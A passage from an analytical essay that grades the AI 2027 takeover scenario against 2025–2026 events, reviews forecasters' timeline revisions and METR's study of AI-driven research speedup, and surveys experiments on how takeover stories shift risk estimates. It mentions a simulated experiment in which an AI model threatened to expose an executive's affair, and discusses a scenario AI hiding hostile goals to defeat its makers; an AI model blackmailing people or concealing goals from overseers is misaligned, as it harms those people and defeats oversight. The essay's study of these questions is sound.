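| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Some of the scenario's qualitative successes were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that its account of how companies train an AI to follow a written list of principles was already true when they published it. Others were real forecasts, such as the prediction that computer-using assistants would struggle to find users while specialized coding agents changed programmers' work.

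*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier check by an outsider, found in autumn 2025 that events were about a month behind the scenario. A delay of one month in the first six is a pace of 83%, which is faster than 65%, but if it held, events that the scenario places in 2028 would still happen more than six months late.

### What the pace multiplier measures

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each quantity a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI took until October to make the same gain, so its pace was between a third and a half of the scenario's. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the team's figure as 44%.

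The multiplier also turns the scenario's dates into new forecasts:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

The table applies this to the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, at four steady speeds.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
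| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This calculation assumes that the scenario gets the events and their order right and is wrong only about speed. A delay in building chip factories or a sudden jump in AI's usefulness to researchers would break that assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved their result at 65% to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

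The overall pace also depends on how the grader combines the measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 individual predictions, seven of them about computing power. When they averaged within each category and then across categories, they got an overall pace of 58% to 66%. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

As a simplified example, suppose the seven predictions about computing power have a pace of 0.9, and the other eight, in four further categories, have a pace of 0.6. The average over all 15 predictions is 0.74, but the average over the five categories is 0.66. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because they are more uncertain about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. That is a sensible reason, but a critic could choose different categories and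 get a different grade from the same facts.

The measured pace also depends on the starting point. Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure was uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, and pointed out that the team had graded its pace at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the low figure came mainly from a revised estimate of uplift in early 2025. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, but the team now believes it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift has gained only 0.05 of the expected 0.3 from the scenario's starting point, a pace of 17%, but the full 0.3 from the revised starting point. Both calculations are correct, though neither percentage alone shows that the scenario was badly wrong about the level of uplift and roughly right about its growth.

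One measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, got two grades because the team published an incorrect curve with *AI 2027*. The length grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the team's model from April 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published curve. The lower figure is the right one for grading the forecast that readers saw.

The AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in August 2026 and found that overall progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. It dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and estimated uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. These changes may be improvements, but they make the new grade hard to compare with February's. The scenario's worst error was about how much the public cares about AI, which showed no progress in the survey the team chose.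 That error belongs in a grade of the whole story, but it is weak evidence of how fast the technology is advancing.

The August review also found a clear error in the plot. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings its AI companies together into a national effort, but the team thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. The exact story of *AI 2027* is therefore already false, though no one has yet tested whether an AI would turn against its makers.

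### Later, then sooner

The authors' forecasts moved both earlier and later. They moved later during 2025, and by the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029. This means an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
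|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had continued a fast trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, based not on the trend but on how impressed he was by one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the length doubles every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

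By August the team said its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue, and found that both gave dates similar to those from their existing method. They admitted in a footnote that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Their ranges were still very wide, with Lifland giving an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

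They also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. If governments do slow it down, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

### The November update

The largest revision followed an outside investigation of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

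In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). *AI 2027* doesn't reach that speedup until five months later. Reality now seemed to be ahead of the scenario on the measure where it had looked weakest in February, or on a closely related one.

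Everyone who wrote the update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the earliest dates, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

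The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modeling might contain errors but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November, and they hadn't worked out why it was wrong. If METR is right, the authors' model assigned too much probability to slower progress.

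The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. Lorica notes that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Attributing 80% of 1.4 to AI gives a factor of 1.3, which would shrink or reverse the scenario's apparent shortfall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

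Several writers outside the project accepted part of the new forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, saw strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to the point of superintelligence. Davidson is not fully independent of the project, since the November update used one of his models.

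Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He objects that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show whether an AI researcher could quickly become better than experts at everything else, which may require data from the outside world. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. The first objection matters more for a takeover story, because an AI that excels only at AI research still has to learn how to defeat humanity.

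Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared *AI 2027* with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI. The tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability in the scenario are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. So most of the gap is between benchmark tasks and messier real work, and the scenario adds a factor of about three. This doesn't contradict the favorable grade for task length, which compared one benchmark forecast with later results on the same benchmark. A scenario can predict benchmark results well and still exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

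### What the early steps can test

None of these grades covers the takeover itself. Nobody has yet seen whether a superhuman AI would form hostile goals, hide them successfully or defeat the people who tried to stop it. A commenter on Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, a fairly ordinary one until early 2027 and then a massive break, and that the accuracy of the first doesn't imply that the second will happen.

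Success in the first story should raise belief in the second more if that success was unlikely under rival views. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Under that view, each of ten early claims had a 70% chance of coming true, and seven did. If each claim had a 60% chance under the rival view, the reader's 20% should rise only to about 24%. If each had a 30% chance, it should rise to about 88%. These figures treat the claims as independent, so the change should be smaller if the claims overlap.

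Second Thoughts argues that the explosive view and more gradual views make nearly the same predictions about the period before very capable AI arrives. Lifland expects more evidence to separate them in that period, though he accepts that it may be hard to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company whose founders criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both could therefore have made equally accurate predictions about 2025.

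Evidence about hostile goals is even harder to get. The AI in the story behaves well while hiding its goals, so good behavior by a real AI is consistent with it having hostile goals or not having them. Researchers would need a reliable way to read an AI's goals, or an AI that fails to hide them.

### Scoring a story fairly

Since almost no detailed story comes true as a whole, a fair grader would list its claims separately and ask the author for a probability for each. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

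(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose seven of a story's ten claims come true.

| Probability the author gave each claim | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The same story scores better than coin-flipping if its author was 70% sure of each claim, but worse if the author was 95% sure. Kokotajlo gave no probability for most of the claims in either story, so nobody can calculate this score for them. Grading every sentence as if he had been certain would be unfair, since he says he expected to get many things wrong, but letting an author choose the probabilities afterward would be worse.

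The grader also needs a simpler forecast of the same quantity, made on the same date, for comparison. A story that predicts rising revenue deserves little credit if extending the previous year's trend would have done as well. The available comparison is only partial, but it doesn't suggest that detail made the numbers worse. In a separate forecasting survey about 2025, respondents expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual score was 81%. Their forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. *AI 2027* missed the benchmark score by more, though its forecast was for an earlier date. It came much closer on revenue, but only forecast OpenAI's. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, so the scenario's overly high benchmark forecast may reflect its authors'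 general views more than the way they presented them.

Claims that depend on one another should be scored as a group. Otherwise, seven predictions about computing power will outweigh one about whether AI is useful. The grader should also score the outcome separately from how it came about, so that Kokotajlo would get credit for agents in 2025 but lose it for the games. Important events that the story left out should count against it too, because an author could otherwise get a perfect score by predicting only what was nearly certain.

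Forecasters shouldn't be the final judges of their own accuracy. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their measures in a spreadsheet and reported several embarrassing errors, which is more than most forecasters do. But they also chose the measures and categories, and later changed both. Someone outside the project could decide now which claims about 2027 to grade, how to weight them and which forecasts to compare them with, before anyone knows which choices would make the scenario look better.

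## What readers take away

Many people learn about a takeover story from a headline or a summary, so they see the author's hedges only if somebody passes them on. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, The New York Times ran an article about it by Kevin Roose, headlined "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". "Forecast" is a fair word, since the scenario's authors said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. But someone who read only the headline wouldn't learn that the foreword calls the scenario one of many possible futures, or that Kokotajlo and Lifland both had median AGI dates later than 2027.

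In January 2026, after Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline included the word "possible", but the revised dates were for milestones such as automated coding, which may or may not lead to a takeover. By November the authors had moved their dates earlier again, so anyone who remembers only the January headline will be wrong about which way the forecasts last moved.

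The scenario also reached politicians. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. His remark doesn't show whether the scenario changed his estimate of the danger. To measure a change in belief, researchers have to question people before and after they read something, or compare people who read different things. A few studies have done this with warnings about AI.

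### Experts who read a vivid scenario

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether different texts would change the views of people who work in AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about one in ten responded. The respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Then they read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

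One text, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarized the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was the closest to a takeover story. Field chose it as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, served as a baseline.

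People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's readers responded much like WIRED's. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four. In written comments, one participant dismissed their text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared theirs to the books of Kurzweil, the futurist whose predictions prompted Yudkowsky's 2006 complaint about detail.

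Field suggests that experts hold one of two stable worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't, and that a short text rarely moves them from one to the other. That may be right, but the study was too small to tell. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. Groups that small can reliably show a difference between two texts only if it is at least around 0.8 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.5 if researchers adjust for each person's earlier answers. The average effect of vividness in Blondé and Girandola's analysis was 0.31 at most, so the study could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

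A clear difference would also have been hard to interpret, because the four texts differed in author, subject and argument as well as in vividness. The participants rated how much they agreed with statements, so nobody knows whether their probability estimates changed.

Field also found that 63% of participants had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Defenders of takeover stories similarly say that people underrate dangers nobody has described to them. But the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more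 reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single AI safety fellowship, where they would have learned the vocabulary whatever its merits.

### An audience at Harvard

The audience at a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the event, which was held at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the book's coauthor, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

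Attendees answered the same questions on their phones before and after. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys and had answers the researchers could match. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 didn't change it.

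| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers and experts started with similar estimates, and the event moved them apart. The experts' drop comes from two people and could easily be chance, but the newcomers' larger change is well supported. It also fits the As-If Machine study of personal stories, where people who knew little about science funding changed their attitudes most.

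The newcomers may have learned something that the others already knew, or they may have been less able to spot a weak argument. Kestin and Soares favor the first explanation, partly because people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. This is weak support, since a talk that misleads people usually makes them more confident too.

The event had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they felt Soares expected it, even though the survey was anonymous. A second audience, listening to a talk on something else, would have shown how much answers change without Soares's argument. Soares gave the talk and coauthored both the book and the study, so a repeat by someone with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

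The audience was also unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a nearly identical question that did not assume companies proceed unimpeded. People who start at 50% and choose to spend an evening on this book may respond very differently from people who start at 5% and come across it by accident.

That assumption may also make the rise look bigger than it was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments or others will step in, and the talk doesn't change their view of what would happen in that case. A 6-point rise in their answer to the survey question then adds only 3 points to their overall estimate.

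Soares summarized an argument, which is the study's main limitation as a test of the complaint about added detail in takeover stories. That complaint applies only to Sable's story, and the study can't separate the story's effect from that of the case in Part I of the book.

### Warnings compared with neutral articles

Hou's study did have a comparison group. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 Americans with no background in computer science answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, as in "the model thinks", changes how people think about it. They randomly assigned participants articles about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products, and wrote each set in a human-sounding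 version and a plainer one.

The human-sounding language made little or no difference, which might surprise critics of takeover stories, since those stories depend on describing AI systems as plotting, hiding and wanting things. But replacing a few verbs in an explanatory article is a much smaller change than making an AI the villain of a novel.

A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of warnings, which contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report of an experiment in which an AI model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. These include some vivid episodes, but none tells the story of a takeover. Afterward, the group thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The researchers found no clear change in how much they worried about losing control of AI.

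A change in the questions probably explains that last result. It would otherwise be surprising, if warnings work at all, because loss of control was one of the packet's main subjects. Beforehand, people rated statements that are easy to accept, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterward, they rated more extreme ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. With that change, agreement would tend to fall even if nobody's views had changed, and it fell in every group.

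The people who read neutral articles answered the same questions, so their scores show roughly how much of the change came from the wording. The table combines the four neutral groups, weighting each by its size. All three measures use five-point scales.

| Measure | Change after the warnings | Average change after neutral articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
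| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The warnings seem to have made people more worried about losing control than the neutral articles did. Hou and colleagues didn't test this difference, and its size depends on which neutral articles are included in the comparison. Agreement fell much less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. The difference is about 0.2 when the comparison includes only the language-model groups.

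On this interpretation, a text can change people's minds about AI in less than an hour. But the warnings contained information that the neutral articles lacked, including the blackmail experiment, which the AI company Anthropic had run as a simulation. People who learn about such an experiment may be right to trust safety testing less. The study also ended when people finished reading, so the effect could have disappeared by the next day.

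### Named risks and near dates

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, found that students worried less about AI risks in concrete settings than in the abstract, which is the opposite of what we would expect if vividness alone made dangers seem greater. They asked 139 students, most of them in computer or data science, to rate their concern about 12 named risks, such as privacy and job displacement, and the risk in ten realistic uses of AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the named risks averaged 3.70 and the realistic uses 3.10, although the paper also gives the second average as 2.98.

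For instance, the students rated privacy and data security 3.98 as a named risk, but rated a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits 3.14. The difference was largest for psychological effects, which they rated 3.63 by name, compared with 2.38 for an assistant that manages daily tasks.

This counts against the simplest version of the vividness claim, but it is a weak test of takeover stories. The descriptions of AI uses deliberately didn't name the risk, and nothing went wrong in them, whereas a takeover story shows the harm happening. The named risks were also broader. "Privacy" covers every way AI could expose personal data, but the smart-home question covers only one product, so a lower score for the product is reasonable.

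If anything, the result supports the defenders' case. The students who knew the most about AI rated the named risks higher than students in other fields did, but they did not rate the realistic uses as clearly riskier than the other students did. Apparently, a person can know that a danger exists and still not notice it in an ordinary product. A story in which the product causes harm might help them notice it.

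A date is another detail that could make a danger feel closer, and *AI 2027* has one in its title. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how dates affect worry about jobs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a university announcement that includes their article's abstract, describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read forecasts that AI would transform work and cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of policies such as retraining. Reading a forecast did raise concern on average, but it didn't change support for policies.

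A second announcement, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024 and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggest that people may have found this forecast more believable than a claim that the change was imminent.

If so, a close date makes the danger more urgent for readers who believe it, but makes other readers doubt the whole forecast. People in the satellite experiment who found their story implausible may have reacted like the second group. Some of that doubt is reasonable, because job losses by 2026 are less likely than job losses by 2060. But people may respond differently to a date for an AI takeover, because losing control of civilization is far less familiar than losing a job.

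### One public, two very different estimates

Even a well-designed study needs a reliable way to measure how likely people think a takeover is, because the wording of the question may affect their answers more than anything they have just read.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, held a tournament on threats to human survival. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament brought together experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also surveyed 912 members of the public. They were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

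The institute first asked people for percentages. In a follow-up with the same sample, it asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead. It also gave them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First estimate divided by second |
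|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No text in the studies above had an effect nearly this large. At the Harvard event, the mean estimate rose by a factor of about 1.13.

The follow-up introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. People who are asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, which makes it awkward to express a chance of one in a million. The examples probably lowered people's estimates by making tiny probabilities seem normal. Most readers of takeover stories may be more easily swayed than superforecasters, who use probabilities all the time.

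An estimate is inflated if it is higher than the evidence justifies. Nobody knows the true probability of AI takeover, so researchers might instead try to show that a story moved people away from their earlier beliefs. The survey suggests that many people had no definite earlier belief. If someone answers 2% to one question and 1 in 30 million to another, researchers can't tell which answer a story has inflated.

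The choice of scale also affects which changes a study can detect. A reader who answers in percentages might double their estimate from 2% to 4% after reading a story, a rise of 2 percentage points. A reader who answers as "1 in X" might double theirs from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 15 million, a rise of almost zero percentage points. Attendees at Harvard chose among seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5%". Someone whose estimate rose more than a millionfold that evening, from 1 in 30 million to 4%, would have given the same answer twice.

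Formats also change how people react to figures they are given. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage, such as 5%, than as a frequency, such as 1 in 20. It advises writers to give both, and to avoid comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. In the institute's survey, "1 in X" went with much lower estimates, but respondents there had to produce the number themselves instead of reacting to a fixed one.

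An author who tells readers that a story has a 20% chance of coming true could add that it would come true in 20 out of 100 futures like ours. A researcher who wants to know what readers concluded should ask them in more than one format.

### The missing trial

None of these studies varied the amount of detail in a takeover story while keeping the rest of it the same. A trial that does this is needed to answer the central question about these stories, which is whether the detail itself makes people think takeover is more likely.

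Researchers could assign people at random to four groups.

| Group | What people read about AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Bare outcome | A short definition |
| Outline | The definition and the main steps of a story, in plain sentences |
| Full story | The same steps, with characters, dates and scenes |
| Full story and counter-story | The full story, then an equally detailed one with the same beginning in which people stay in control |

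The first three groups would also read unrelated text, so everyone spent the same time reading. All four would then estimate the probability of AI takeover by any route before 2100.

Suppose the averages were 5% for the bare outcome, 8% for the outline and 12% for the full story. The 3-point rise from the bare outcome to the outline would come from describing a route that people hadn't considered, and might be a reasonable correction. The 4-point rise from the outline to the full story would be harder to defend, because both have the same steps. If the fourth group averaged 8%, a counter-story would have cancelled the extra effect of the storytelling. If the outline and the full story both averaged 8%, critics would have to give up the claim that vivid detail inflates people's estimates, at least for that story.

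The researchers would have to include the full story's explanations in the outline. For example, if a scene explains how an AI could pay people to work for it, the outline needs that explanation too. Otherwise the trial would again mix the effect of vividness with the effect of information.

The trial could also detect some errors even if no one knows the true risk. Half of each group would estimate the chance of takeover by any route, and the other half the chance of takeover by the story's route, such as one that begins with the theft of an AI model. If the average estimate for the story's route were higher, at least one of the averages would have to be wrong, as in the Poland study. Comparing the groups would show whether a full story makes this error more common than an outline does.

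Researchers could test accuracy directly by asking questions that will be resolved soon. For example, participants could estimate the chance that a leading AI company will report the theft of a model within a year, and the researchers could later calculate everyone's Brier score. If readers of the full story did worse than readers of the outline because their estimates were too high, that would be good evidence that the story inflated them. If they did better, the story would have helped them. However, people who forecast the next year accurately could still be wrong about takeover.

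The trial would need far more people than Field's study. Researchers need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.31 standard deviations between two groups. For the more cautious estimate of 0.17, they need about 540 per group, or nearly 2,200 in all. Splitting each group between two questions would roughly double that. These numbers are practical for an online study, since Menon and Zhang had 2,440 participants.

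The researchers would need several stories, because people might respond to the plot or writing quality of a single one. They could use Christiano's gradual loss of control, Clymer's account of U3 and the story of Sable, and prepare an outline of each. They should record how much each person already knew about the subject, since at Harvard newcomers changed their views the most. Half the participants could answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". If a story raised estimates in only one format, it would be hard to say that the story had changed people's beliefs.

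They should also ask again a month later. The effect could grow if people remember the scenes but forget the hedges, or it could fade if they lose interest and return to their earlier view.

The same trial could test whether hedges work. Some readers would see the author's probability in the first paragraph and others in a footnote, and everyone would later say what probability they thought the author had given.
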